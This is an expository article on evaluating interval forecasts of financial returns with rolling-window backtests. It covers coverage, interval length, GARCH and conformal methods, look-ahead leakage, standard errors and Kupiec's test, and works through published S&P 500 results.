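# Rolling-window evaluation of interval forecasts for financial returns

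## What is an interval forecast of a return?

An interval forecast of a financial return is a range that a forecaster issues in advance and that should contain the return with a stated probability. On Monday evening, for example, a forecaster might give a 90% probability that Tuesday's return on a stock index will be between −1.6% and +1.7%. Banks and investors want ranges because a single number helps them little. The best guess for tomorrow's return on a heavily traded asset is usually close to zero, but a risk limit or a capital reserve depends on how far from zero the return could land. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, treats value-at-risk, a standard estimate of possible loss, as an interval forecast with only a lower limit. In 1998, US regulators began to base part of banks' capital requirements on value-at-risk.

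Forecasters usually use rolling-window evaluation on past data to check whether a method's ranges contain the return as often as their stated probability implies. They fit the method to the most recent window of data, forecast the next return, then move forward one day and fit again. They average the results over hundreds or thousands of days.

### Returns, limits and the nominal level

The return on date t is the change in the logarithm of the price, in percent: y_t = 100 × (log P_t − log P_{t−1}). If the price rises from 100 to 101, the log return is 0.995% and the ordinary percentage change is 1%. The two are nearly equal for daily moves.

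*Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) defines an interval forecast as a lower and an upper limit between which the future value should lie with a prescribed probability. The limits for date t are L_t and U_t. The prescribed probability, called the nominal level, is 1−α, usually 90% or 95%, so a return should fall outside the limits with probability α. A return inside the interval is called a hit, and one outside it is called a miss.

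Suppose daily returns follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1%. A normal variable falls within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean with probability 90%. The 90% interval therefore runs from −1.645% to +1.645% and is 3.29 percentage points long. A 95% interval uses a multiplier of 1.96 and is 3.92 percentage points long.

Some textbooks call this range a confidence interval. Chatfield prefers "prediction interval", because a confidence interval normally concerns a fixed but unknown parameter, such as the mean return, while the forecast concerns a value that is still random. For the returns just described, a 90% confidence interval for the mean is about 0.21 points wide after 250 days of data and about 0.02 points wide after 25,000. The interval forecast stays 3.29 points wide however much data accumulates, because tomorrow's return is uncertain even when the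 mean is known exactly.

In practice nobody knows the standard deviation either. Chatfield puts the effect of estimated parameters on coverage at the order of 1/n for n observations, which is small in most applications but may not be when n is below about 50. *Interval Forecasts and Parameter Uncertainty* (Hansen, 2006) corrects for this effect by adjusting the endpoints in proportion to the uncertainty of the estimates. A wrong model, or a change in the world after the model is fitted, usually affects coverage more. Both help explain why intervals in practice tend to be too narrow to contain the stated share of future observations, a pattern discussed in *Calculating Interval Forecasts* (Chatfield, 1993).

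### Volatility clustering and heavy tails

The worked example assumes a constant standard deviation and a normal distribution. Financial returns have neither.

Volatility, the standard deviation of returns, comes in spells: large moves of either sign tend to follow large moves, and quiet days follow quiet days. Most of the studies behind *Answering the Critics*, a defence of volatility models, find pronounced persistence of this kind in returns at daily and lower frequencies. The standard description is GARCH, a model in which today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and yesterday's squared return. Lopez simulates returns from one such model:

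variance tomorrow = 0.075 + 0.10 × (today's return)² + 0.85 × variance today.

With returns in percent, the long-run variance is 0.075/(1 − 0.95) = 1.5, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.22%. A return of −4% on a day with that variance raises the next day's variance to 2.95 and the standard deviation to 1.72%. The excess variance then shrinks by 5% a day on average, so half of it remains after thirteen or fourteen trading days.

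A fixed interval does not adjust to such swings. If volatility doubles to 2%, the limits of the 3.29-point interval lie 0.82 standard deviations from zero, and the probability of a hit drops from 90% to 59%. Misses then occur about four times as often as forecast. If volatility instead halves to 0.5%, the same interval catches 99.9% of returns and is far longer than necessary.

Heavy tails mean that extreme returns occur more often than a normal distribution with the same variance implies. Under a normal distribution, a return more than four standard deviations from the mean occurs about once in 15,800 days, or 63 years of trading. Under a Student-t distribution with six degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed alternative, it occurs about once in 370 days. The effect on the interval's length depends on the nominal level. For a standard deviation of 1%, the 90% interval is 3.17 percentage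 points long under the t distribution, slightly shorter than under the normal, because the t distribution has more mass near the centre as well as in the tails. At 95% the interval is 4.00 points long under the t distribution and 3.92 under the normal, and at 99% the lengths are 6.05 and 5.15. At the usual levels, heavy tails affect the length of the interval less than they affect how far outside it the misses fall. Chatfield's remedy is to replace the normal multiplier with one from a heavier-tailed distribution or from the model's own past errors.

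The two features are related. Pooling calm and turbulent days produces heavy tails even if the return on each single day is normal.

### Average coverage, conditional coverage and the ideal interval

Average coverage is the share of evaluated dates that are hits. Conditional coverage is the probability of a hit given what the forecaster knew when issuing the interval. A series of interval forecasts can have exactly the right average coverage even if its conditional coverage is wrong every day.

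In a hypothetical market, calm and turbulent days are equally common, and everyone knows beforehand which kind is coming. Returns are normal, with a standard deviation of 1% on calm days and 2% on turbulent ones. A forecaster who ignores the difference and always issues the range from −2.615% to +2.615% gets 90% average coverage, but the probability that the range contains the return is 99.1% on calm days and 80.9% on turbulent ones. Lopez makes the general point that forecasts that ignore changing variance may have correct coverage over the whole period but incorrect coverage at any given time.

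The ideal interval is the one a forecaster would issue if they knew the true conditional distribution of the return. At the 90% level, it runs from the 5% quantile of that distribution, which has 5% of the probability below it, to the 95% quantile, which has 5% above it. In the two-state market, it is 3.29 points long on calm days and 6.58 on turbulent days, and its conditional coverage is 90% on both. Its average length there is 4.94 points, which is shorter than the fixed range's 5.23. Nobody can observe the ideal interval for real returns, so researchers can measure how far a method falls from it only in simulations.

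Placing the limits at these two quantiles is a convention. Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour (2011), in *Testing interval forecasts*, list two other choices, a symmetric range around the point forecast and the smallest region with the required probability. All three coincide when the distribution is symmetric with a single peak. For skewed returns they differ, and the smallest region is shorter than the range between the quantiles.

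Work on interval forecasts under changing volatility goes back at least to 1989, when Clive Granger, Halbert White and Mark Kamstra published an analysis of intervals from ARCH models. ARCH, the forerunner of GARCH, makes the variance depend only on past squared returns. In *Evaluating interval forecasts*, Christoffersen (1998) objected that most of the literature assumed a constant error variance even where the data clearly contradicted it, and checked only average coverage. He required correct conditional coverage instead. Dumitrescu and colleagues explain that, when the only information used is the past record of hits and misses, this condition means that misses are independent and each occurs with probability α.

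### How the methods build their intervals

The simplest method, historical simulation, sorts the most recent returns and takes the interval's limits from the sorted list. With 500 returns, a 90% interval runs roughly from the 25th smallest to the 25th largest. The method needs no model of volatility, but it reacts slowly when volatility changes, since a turbulent week makes up only five of the 500 returns.

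A GARCH forecaster estimates an equation for the variance from past returns, uses it to compute the next day's standard deviation, and multiplies that by quantiles of an assumed distribution, normal or Student-t, to get the ends of the interval. The interval widens the day after a large move. RiskMetrics, a popular shortcut, fixes the weights in this equation at 0.94 on the previous variance and 0.06 on the latest squared return instead of estimating them.

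Filtered historical simulation combines the two approaches by taking the shape of the tails from past data and the scale from a GARCH model. The forecaster subtracts the fitted mean from each past return and divides the result by the GARCH volatility for that date. The forecaster then takes quantiles of these standardised values and multiplies them by the volatility forecast for tomorrow.

Quantile regression models each limit directly as a function of predictors, without first specifying a distribution for the return. In *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)*, Aich, Aich and Jain (2025) use as predictors the last five returns, the standard deviation of the last twenty returns, and the square and sign of the latest return. They fit the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles separately with ensembles of decision trees.

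Bootstrap methods draw past model errors at random, with replacement, and use them to simulate many possible next returns. The interval runs between two quantiles of the simulated returns. Refitting the model to simulated return histories also accounts for uncertainty in its parameters. *Bootstrapping forecast intervals in ARCH models* (Miguel and Olave, 1999) applied the idea to models of changing volatility. *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (Dai, Wu and Politis, 2026) describes a version that doesn't need a parametric model. It converts each return into its position, between 0 and 1, in an estimated conditional distribution, resamples the positions, and converts them back into returns.

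Conformal prediction sets an interval's length from the ranked sizes of past forecast errors. In its basic form, the forecaster ranks the absolute values of the m most recent errors and extends the interval on either side of the point forecast by the k-th smallest, where k is (m+1)(1−α) rounded up. With 60 errors and a 95% level, k is 58. Conformalized quantile regression applies the same ranking to how far past returns fell outside or inside a fitted quantile range, and moves both limits accordingly.

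Aich and colleagues ran most of these methods on the same 1,448 dates between January 2019 and May 2025, with a nominal level of 95%. For the S&P 500 index of US stocks they obtained these averages:

| Method | Average coverage | Average length (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 93.2% | 5.07 |
| GARCH with Student-t errors | 95.0% | 4.61 |
| Filtered historical simulation | 94.7% | 4.49 |
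| Quantile regression alone | 83.8% | 3.16 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 95.1% | 5.18 |

The two methods that model volatility came closer to 95% coverage than historical simulation did, with shorter intervals. The two-state market shows the same pattern, because lengthening the interval only when volatility is high reduces the average length. Quantile regression alone fell far short of 95%, probably because flexible trees overfit the 192 observations available for each fit. The conformal step corrected its average coverage by lengthening the intervals by two points. Length also depends heavily on the asset, and the GARCH intervals for Bitcoin averaged 16.6 points.

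### Exchangeability

The guarantee of conformal prediction requires no model of returns, only that they be exchangeable. Random variables are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but dependent variables can be too. If a coin toss set the volatility for a whole decade, the decade's returns would be dependent, since one large return would make others more likely, but they would still be exchangeable because their order would carry no information.

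The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If 60 past errors and the next one are exchangeable and there are no ties, the next error is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the ranking. It is therefore no larger than the 58th smallest past error with probability 58/61, or 95.1%. This probability is an average over possible samples of past and future errors, so even under exchangeability, coverage in a particular state of the market can be above or below 95%.

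Volatility clustering breaks the condition because a history with its large moves bunched together is more probable than the same returns shuffled. Suppose the 60 errors all come from days with 1% volatility, and volatility then doubles. The next error is much more likely to rank near the top, and the probability of a hit falls from 95% to roughly two in three. Using only recent errors helps the method adapt, but Aich and colleagues stress that a rolling window does not make returns exchangeable, and they claim no guarantee for their financial series.

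Dai and colleagues try to restore the condition before ranking anything, by applying the conformal step to the positions between 0 and 1 described above, which would be independent if the estimated conditional distribution were exact. They prove a bound on the error in average coverage for series whose next value depends only on a fixed number of recent values and whose dependence fades quickly enough. They also show that conditional coverage approaches the nominal level as the sample grows.

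## How is a rolling-window backtest run, and what does it report?

A rolling-window backtest shows how a method would have performed on real past returns, even when the method's assumptions fail. Conformal methods need this check as much as any other, because their coverage guarantee does not hold when volatility clusters.

### The procedure

With n returns in hand, the forecaster proceeds as follows:

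1. Choose the estimation window w before looking at any results.
2. Fit the method to the first w returns.
3. Issue the interval [L, U] for the next return.
4. Observe that return.
5. Record whether it was a hit or a miss, and the length of the interval.
6. Move one step forward by dropping the oldest return from the window and adding the newest. Refit, and continue until the last return has been scored.

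The first scored return is number w+1 and the last is number n, so the evaluation sample contains P = n − w dates. With 1,000 daily returns and a window of 250, the forecaster scores 750 intervals. Nearly every scored return later enters the estimation window, which is legitimate because the forecaster would have known it by then.

Conformal methods that rank past forecast errors often use more data. They need w returns to make the first forecast and another m forecasts to fill the calibration window, which leaves P = n − w − m intervals to score. Wang and Girolimetto (2026), in *conformalForecast*, describe an R package that keeps the two windows separate. They ran it on 2,784 quarter-hourly electricity prices from New South Wales with w = 192 and m = 192, which left 2,400 one-step intervals.

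Refitting at every step can be slow, so many forecasters refit less often. The tutorial *Backtesting* (datawookie.dev, 2024) fits a GARCH model to daily returns on Tata Steel shares, using a 500-day window and refitting every 50 days. It produces 984 forecasts from 20 fits. The coefficients stay fixed between refits, but the volatility forecast still updates with each new return, so the intervals still widen and narrow.

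### Rolling, expanding and fixed estimation samples

Dropping the oldest return at each step is a choice. West and McCracken (1995), in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*, distinguish three schemes that are common in forecasting research. A rolling scheme keeps the sample size constant. An expanding scheme, which they call recursive, keeps every past observation. A fixed scheme estimates the parameters once, on the first w observations, and uses them for all later forecasts, although new data still enter those forecasts as inputs. For the last of 521 returns and w = 100, the three schemes use these observations:

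| Scheme | Observations used to fit the method for return 521 |
|---|---|
| Rolling | 421 to 520 |
| Expanding | 1 to 520 |
| Fixed | 1 to 100 |

"Rolling-origin evaluation" means only that the forecast date moves forward; the estimation sample may be either rolling or expanding. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, reports that most practitioners prefer the expanding sample, especially for short series, because it uses all the data. For returns, the rolling sample has a clear advantage because it eventually drops data from a crisis or calm spell that no longer describes the market, although the fit is noisier.

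The choice of scheme also affects how errors in the estimated parameters accumulate. West and McCracken calculate this effect for the average forecast error in linear models. When the evaluation sample is as long as the first estimation sample, parameter error doubles the variance of that average under the fixed scheme, leaves it unchanged under the expanding scheme and cuts it by a third under the rolling one. Under the fixed scheme, a single misestimated parameter pushes every forecast in the same direction. Under the rolling scheme, a run of unexpectedly high returns raises the later estimates, so later errors tend to be negative and partly offset the earlier ones. The calculation covers forecast errors, not hits, but an interval method that underestimates volatility in the first window may likewise produce intervals that are all too short under the fixed scheme.

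### Information from the future

Each interval may use only information available when it is issued. Keeping the dates in order doesn't guarantee this. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that forecasters often normalise, smooth or decompose a whole series before splitting it into past and future, which lets information from later values into earlier forecasts.

Some kinds of leak distort a backtest much more than others. In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran backtests of stock-picking models on US and Chinese shares, breaking one rule at a time and leaving everything else unchanged. They measured the effect on the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's average return relative to its volatility. For a linear model on US shares with a five-day horizon, the ratio was 0.68 with no rule broken. Computing rolling features from days on both sides of the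 decision date raised it by 19.43, while normalising the features on the full sample left it unchanged to two decimals. Full-sample normalisation added at most 0.38 in any of the 24 combinations of market, model and horizon.

Centred features leak future data into interval forecasts too. A common predictor of tomorrow's volatility is the standard deviation of the last twenty returns. If the twenty-day window is instead centred on the forecast date, the predictor includes the return that the interval is meant to contain.

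The reassuring result on normalisation carries over less well to interval forecasts. Zhang and colleagues' portfolios hold the shares with the highest scores, and rescaling every score by the same factor leaves their order unchanged. An interval forecast, however, depends largely on scale. Suppose returns are normal, with a standard deviation of 1% in the first year and 2% in the second. A 90% interval built from the standard deviation over both years behaves like the fixed range in the two-state market. It is too wide in the first year and too narrow in the second, yet it covers about 90% of returns overall, so it looks successful. Nobody could have issued that interval in the first year, because it uses returns from the second. A forecaster who had seen only the first year would have started the second with much narrower limits, and returns would have fallen outside them far too often until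 the rolling window contained enough second-year data.

Using full-sample volatility distorts the backtest when it helps set the interval's length. Dividing all returns by a full-sample constant is harmless if the forecaster then runs historical simulation and multiplies the limits by the same constant, because the interval is the same as it would be without scaling.

Tuning w on the evaluation dates is a subtler leak, because the choice of w uses later results even if each interval is computed only from earlier data. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, describe a researcher who tries many windows and reports only the most favourable. Ordinary significance tests then find predictive ability too often, because they do not account for the search. Researchers have room to search because there is no standard window. In the exchange-rate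 studies that Rossi and Inoue list, windows range from 93 to 216 observations for monthly data and from 42 to 104 for quarterly data. A forecaster can avoid the problem by choosing w on an early stretch of data and scoring the intervals on a later one, or by reporting every window tried.

### The three summary measures

The backtest produces two columns of numbers, one of hits and one of lengths. Let h_t equal 1 if L_t ≤ y_t ≤ U_t and 0 otherwise. With every sum running over the evaluated dates, from t = w+1 to t = n, the usual summaries are:

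average coverage = (1/P) × Σ h_t

average length = (1/P) × Σ (U_t − L_t)

length spread = √[ Σ (U_t − L_t − average length)² / (P − 1) ]

Some software divides by P instead of P − 1 in the last formula. With several hundred dates the difference is negligible.

A toy backtest with five dates shows the arithmetic. All figures are in percent, and the lengths are in percentage points.

| Date | Interval | Return | Result | Length |
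|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6 to +1.8 | +0.4 | hit | 3.4 |
| 2 | −1.5 to +1.7 | −2.1 | miss | 3.2 |
| 3 | −2.3 to +2.5 | +1.9 | hit | 4.8 |
| 4 | −2.2 to +2.4 | −0.7 | hit | 4.6 |
| 5 | −1.9 to +2.1 | +0.2 | hit | 4.0 |

Four hits on five dates give an average coverage of 80%. The lengths add up to 20.0, so the average length is 4.0 points. The deviations from that average are −0.6, −0.8, +0.8, +0.6 and 0. Their squares add up to 2.0, so the length spread is √(2.0/4), or about 0.71 points.

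Coverage and length have to be read together, because an interval that always ran from −100% to +100% would contain nearly every return but be useless as a forecast. The spread of lengths is harder to interpret. Intervals should lengthen when volatility rises, so a spread of zero would be a fault in a market whose volatility changes.

None of the three measures reflects the size of a miss. On date 2 the return fell 0.6 points below the lower limit, but a return of −15% would have produced the same summary. The interval score does reflect the size, because it is the interval's length plus a penalty for how far the return falls outside the interval.

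### Variants of the three measures

Many researchers report the median length beside the average, because a few very long intervals can dominate an average. If the interval on date 3 of the toy backtest had been 14.8 points long instead of 4.8, the average length would have risen from 4.0 to 6.0, but the median would have stayed at 4.0. With some methods, such as adaptive conformal prediction, a single interval can make the average infinite. Adaptive conformal prediction changes its working miss rate after every hit or miss, and Wang and Girolimetto note that this rate can leave the range between 0 and 1 and produce an interval of infinite length.

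The choice between average and median can reverse a ranking. In Wang and Girolimetto's application to electricity prices, with a nominal level of 90% and results pooled over four forecast horizons, three of the methods compared as follows, with lengths in Australian dollars per megawatt-hour:

| Method | Average coverage | Average length | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic conformal prediction | 90.5% | 53.0 | 49.6 |
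| Adaptive conformal prediction | 89.9% | 55.9 | 50.1 |
| Feedback control of the interval limits | 89.0% | 52.8 | 52.3 |

Of the three methods, feedback control has the shortest intervals on average but the longest median interval. Its interval lengths are spread fairly evenly around the centre, while the other two methods produce shorter intervals on most dates and much longer ones on a few.

Another variant expresses length relative to a benchmark, which allows comparisons between series with different volatility. *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* (Chudý, Karmakar and Wu, 2020) divides the median interval length by the distance between two quantiles of the observed outcomes, which at the 90% level are the 5% and 95% quantiles. A ratio of 1 means the typical interval is as long as the range that held the middle 90% of outcomes. The paper applies the measure to forecasts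 of the average S&P 500 return over the next 20 days, using daily returns from 1926 to 2014 and a rolling window of 260 days. One bootstrap method covered 89.9% of outcomes with a ratio of 0.87, and a more cautious Bayesian method covered 92.0% with a ratio of 1.06.

The ratio's denominator can be a poor benchmark. For squared returns, which remain high or low for long periods, the same bootstrap method covered 92.6% of outcomes with a ratio of 0.39. For interest rates on three-month US Treasury bills, the ratio fell to 0.05. Chudý and colleagues attribute such low ratios to the denominator, because outcomes vary far more over nine decades than within any one period, so intervals that follow local conditions look short by comparison. These ratios can be used to compare two methods on one series, but comparing them between a persistent series and a less persistent one is risky.

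Average coverage also doesn't show which side the misses fall on. A 90% interval with limits at the 5% and 95% quantiles should miss equally often below and above. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) counts the two kinds of miss separately. In one of its simulations, with strongly skewed independent data, a standard conformal interval had an average coverage of 90.5%, close to ideal, but every miss, to three decimals, was on the low side. An investor who used the lower limit as a 5% loss threshold would have seen losses exceed it nearly twice as often as expected. In the paper's test on daily returns of three exchange-traded funds, with a target of 10% in each tail, both a GARCH model and standard conformal intervals had too many misses at the lower end and too few at the upper.

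Forecasters can also average results over a moving sub-period instead of the whole evaluation sample. Wang and Girolimetto plot the coverage of the latest 100 intervals, which span 25 hours of electricity trading. This coverage fluctuated noticeably, even though coverage over the whole sample was near 90%. Their software package returns the hit or miss for every date, the average and median length, moving averages of coverage and length, and the interval score, each broken down by forecast horizon.

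### A backtest on the S&P 500

Dai and colleagues end their comparison of bootstrap and conformal methods with a rolling-window backtest on 521 weekly log returns on the S&P 500 from January 1988 to December 1997. Following earlier work on this series, they assume that the distribution of next week's return depends only on this week's return. A turbulent month therefore affects the next interval only through its last week's return and as part of the data in the estimation window.

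All four methods start by estimating that conditional distribution from the w latest pairs of consecutive returns, giving more weight to pairs whose first return resembles the current one. The estimate gives each past return its position between 0 and 1, and from there the methods differ:

- **Bootstrap (MF, for "model-free").** The forecaster resamples the positions, simulates new return histories from them and records how far the simulated next return falls from its prediction. Quantiles of these simulated errors, added to the actual prediction, give the limits.
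- **Leave-one-out bootstrap (PMF).** The procedure is the same, except that the forecaster leaves each return out when estimating the distribution that determines its position. A return that helps to shape its own distribution looks less extreme than a new return would, and leaving it out removes this flattery.
- **Conformal (MDCP).** The forecaster tries many candidate values for the next return. Each candidate joins the data, the distribution is estimated again, and the candidate stays in the interval if more than a share α of all positions, its own included, are at least as far from the middle as its own.
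- **Leave-one-out conformal (PMDCP).** This combines the test of candidates with leave-one-out positions.

Dai and colleagues ran each method with windows of 100 and 250 weeks (about two and five years) at nominal levels of 90% and 95%. The table gives interval lengths in percentage points, with the number of hits in brackets.

| Window and method | Coverage at 90% | Average length | Length spread | Coverage at 95% | Average length | Length spread |
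|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **w = 100** | | | | | | |
| Bootstrap | 85.75% (361) | 4.86 | 1.15 | 88.84% (374) | 5.83 | 1.40 |
| Leave-one-out bootstrap | 87.89% (370) | 5.42 | 1.31 | 93.82% (395) | 6.78 | 1.74 |
| Conformal | 87.17% (367) | 5.20 | 1.26 | 93.35% (393) | 6.51 | 1.68 |
| Leave-one-out conformal | 87.17% (367) | 5.26 | 1.21 | 93.35% (393) | 6.53 | 1.63 |
| **w = 250** | | | | | | |
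| Bootstrap | 85.61% (232) | 4.58 | 0.67 | 91.88% (249) | 5.55 | 0.92 |
| Leave-one-out bootstrap | 87.08% (236) | 4.91 | 0.79 | 92.99% (252) | 6.21 | 1.21 |
| Conformal | 87.08% (236) | 4.88 | 1.36 | 92.99% (252) | 6.19 | 1.58 |
| Leave-one-out conformal | 86.35% (234) | 4.72 | 0.70 | 93.73% (254) | 6.10 | 1.03 |

The published table gives coverage only as a decimal, but the number of hits is easy to recover. The evaluation sample has 521 − 100 = 421 dates for the shorter window and 521 − 250 = 271 for the longer one, so coverage must be a whole number of hits divided by 421 or 271. All sixteen published figures match such a fraction after rounding. For example, 0.8708 is 236/271. This also confirms the number of dates, since no whole number of hits out of 270 rounds to 0.8708.

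Some of the differences between methods are small when counted in hits. At the 90% level with the longer window, the leave-one-out conformal method's hit rate is 0.73 percentage points lower than the ordinary conformal method's, a difference of two weeks in more than five years. The plain bootstrap has a larger shortfall at the 95% level with the shorter window, with 19 to 21 fewer hits than the other methods.

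All sixteen coverage figures are below the nominal level. At the 90% level, about 379 of a method's 421 intervals should contain the return, but the best method's intervals did so only 370 times. The sixteen figures are not independent evidence, because all the methods were tested on the same returns and a single volatile week could have produced a miss for each of them.

Dai and colleagues conclude that the two leave-one-out methods are superior. They say the ordinary conformal method has decent coverage but warn that it can produce very wide intervals, especially with the 250-week window, where its interval lengths have the largest spread of the four methods. Only the spread supports this warning. At the 90% level with that window, the conformal method and the leave-one-out bootstrap have the same number of hits, and the conformal intervals are slightly shorter on average. With the 100-week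 window, the conformal method's spread is slightly smaller than the leave-one-out bootstrap's at both levels, so the case against it in these data comes only from the 250-week window.

The upper and lower halves of the table are harder to compare because they cover different dates. The evaluation starts around December 1989 with the shorter window and around October 1992 with the longer one, so only the first includes the market's fall after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. The shorter average interval lengths in the lower half may reflect the longer window, the calmer period or both.

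A fair comparison would score both windows on the same 271 dates, which requires discarding the first 150 returns before running the 100-week backtest. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) does this with its own windows. Its main analysis uses an expanding sample that starts with 3,000 observations. For rolling windows of 1,500 and 750 observations, it drops the first 1,500 and 2,250 observations, respectively, so that every scheme forecasts the same dates.

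### Spread over dates and spread over repeated samples

The table reports the spread of interval lengths but not the spread of coverage, which a backtest cannot measure. The length of each interval is known exactly when the forecaster issues it, so 271 dates give 271 lengths with a meaningful standard deviation. Calculating the spread of coverage would require the probability of a hit on each date, but only one outcome per date can be observed.

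The standard deviation of the hits adds no information beyond their average. For a column of ones and zeros with average c, it equals √(c(1 − c)), apart from the negligible difference between dividing by P and by P − 1. With a coverage of 87.08%, it is 0.335 regardless of which dates were hits or which method produced the intervals.

In the two-state market of calm and turbulent days, the fixed range and the ideal interval both have average coverage of 90%, and their hits have the same standard deviation, 0.30. These figures don't show that the fixed range's conditional coverage varies between states, with a standard deviation of 9.1 percentage points, compared with zero for the ideal interval.

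A simulation can separate the two cases because the researcher knows the process that generates the data and can draw many possible next values from the same point. Dai and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial series in each of their simulated settings, built one interval at the end of each series, and drew 5,000 possible next values from the true model. The share of the 5,000 values inside an interval estimates its conditional coverage to within about half a percentage point, and the standard deviation of the 1,000 shares measures how much conditional coverage varies. Real data, such as the S&P 500 in a given week of 1994, provide only one next value, so conditional coverage can't be estimated this way.

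Simulation studies also report the spread of results across repeated runs, which is easy to confuse with the length spread. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* repeats each experiment 500 times on new artificial data and gives each result as an average plus or minus a standard deviation over the runs. For independent normal data, its benchmark method has an average length of 3.279 ± 0.060 and a coverage of 0.898 ± 0.006. The 0.060 measures how much the average length varies between artificial histories, not how much interval lengths vary within one.

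Conditional coverage can be poor even when this spread is very small. In the same study's simulations with dependent normal data, adaptive conformal intervals have coverage of 0.901 ± 0.001, against 0.898 ± 0.006 for the benchmark. The adaptive method tends to lengthen its intervals after a miss and shorten them after several hits in a row, which moves average coverage towards 90% in every simulation. This feedback controls the total number of misses but not when they occur.

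The length spread in a backtest measures how much the lengths of individual intervals vary; it is not a margin of error for the average length. For the leave-one-out conformal method at the 90% level and w = 250, an average length of 4.72 points with a spread of 0.70 means that individual lengths typically differed from the average by about 0.70 points. The standard error measures the uncertainty of the average, and it depends on the number of dates and on how strongly the lengths on neighbouring dates are correlated.

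## How precisely are average coverage and average length measured?

A backtest gives one average coverage and one average length from a single stretch of history. Another decade would have given different averages, even if the method and the rules the market followed were the same. The standard error measures the typical size of such differences. A simple formula gives a good first approximation of the standard error for average coverage, but the equivalent formula for average length can understate the error by a factor of ten or more, because intervals on neighbouring dates are computed from nearly the same data.

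### The standard error of average coverage

Suppose each interval contains its return with probability p, independently of the other dates. Each date's score, 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, then has variance p(1−p). The variances of independent scores add up, which gives the number of hits on P dates a variance of P × p(1−p). Dividing the number of hits by P divides the variance by P². Hence

standard error of average coverage = √( p(1−p) / P )

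At a nominal level of 90%, the formula gives a standard error for average coverage of 1.46 percentage points for the 421 dates of the S&P 500 backtest with a 100-week window, and 1.82 points for the 271 dates with a 250-week window. At 95%, the standard errors are 1.06 and 1.32 points. Halving the standard error requires four times as many dates.

The table below shows each method's deviation from the nominal level divided by the standard error. If a method's true coverage equals the nominal level, this ratio falls outside ±1.96 about one time in twenty.

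| Method | w = 100, 90% | w = 100, 95% | w = 250, 90% | w = 250, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | −2.9 | −5.8 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Leave-one-out bootstrap | −1.4 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| Conformal | −1.9 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| Leave-one-out conformal | −1.9 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

Only the plain bootstrap clearly fails. Its 88.8% coverage is nearly six standard errors below the nominal 95%, with 47 misses when about 21 were expected. Using the observed coverage in the formula instead of the nominal level raises the standard error to 1.53 points, and the shortfall is still four standard errors. Misses cluster in turbulent periods, which makes the true standard error larger than the formula implies, but clustering would have to raise the variance almost ninefold to reduce the shortfall from 5.8 standard errors to 1.96.

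Simulations by Dai and colleagues, which used two models with normal and heavier-tailed errors, support this conclusion. At the 95% level, the plain bootstrap's average coverage ranged from 88.3% to 91.4% with 100 observations and from 91.0% to 92.6% with 250. Its coverage on the S&P 500, 88.8% and 91.9%, falls within those ranges. Each simulated figure has a standard error of at most about 0.3 percentage points. The other three methods stayed between 94.0% and 96.2% in the same settings.

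The S&P 500 backtest does not show whether the shortfalls of those three methods are real or due to chance. A longer evaluation sample reduces the standard error. With the 1,448 dates that Aich and colleagues used, the standard error at 95% coverage is 0.57 points. Historical simulation's coverage of 93.2% on the S&P 500 is then 3.2 standard errors low, while filtered historical simulation's shortfall, at 94.7% coverage, could easily be due to chance.

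### Kupiec's test and its power

Risk managers usually test coverage with a likelihood ratio that Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, applied to bank risk models. It compares how probable the observed number of misses is under two assumptions: that the miss probability is the stated α, and that it equals the observed share of misses. With x misses on P dates,

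LR = 2 × [ x log( (x/P) / α ) + (P − x) log( (1 − x/P) / (1 − α) ) ]

If the stated probability is correct and misses are independent, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A forecaster who tests at the 5% level rejects the method when LR exceeds 3.84.

Kupiec's test rejects the plain bootstrap all four times in the table and never rejects another method. The plain bootstrap missed on 47 of 421 dates, which gives an LR of 25.3. The leave-one-out conformal method missed on 37 of 271 dates at the 90% level. Its LR of 3.65 is just short of rejection, although the simpler calculation put its coverage 2.005 standard errors below 90%.

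Passing the test is weak evidence of correct coverage. With 250 dates and a nominal level of 95%, a correct method has 12.5 misses on average, and the test rejects if there are 6 or fewer, or 20 or more. If the true coverage is 93%, the expected number of misses is 17.5, and the probability of a rejection is only 30%. Raising that probability to 80% takes a little over 1,000 dates, or about four years of daily returns. In the S&P 500 backtest, with 271 weeks and a nominal level of 90%, the test would detect a true coverage of 87% only about one time in three.

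Lopez (1999), in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, cites Kupiec's finding that power is low even in moderately large samples. Lopez also warns that the chi-squared cutoff may be inaccurate in small samples, and obtains the exact distribution by simulation. The inaccuracy is mild in the example with 250 dates, where the test rejects a correct method 5.9% of the time instead of 5%.

Bank regulation provides an example of low power. Under the rules that Lopez describes, regulators counted the days in the last 250 on which a bank's loss exceeded its 99% value-at-risk estimate. If there were four or fewer such days, the model was in the green zone and the bank's capital multiplier stayed at its minimum of three. The multiplier rose in steps from the fifth such day and reached four at the tenth. If the days are independent, a correct model leaves the green zone 11% of the time, while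 a model whose true miss rate is 2%, twice the stated rate, stays in it 44% of the time. In *Testing the test*, Karimalis, Alexander and Cerezetti describe Kupiec's test as the most widely used check on such models and warn that its errors can be substantial.

### Comparing the coverage of two methods

Two methods tested on the same dates tend to miss on the same days. If we treated their results as independent, the standard error of the difference in coverage would be about 2.6 percentage points for 90% intervals over 271 dates, which is usually far too large.

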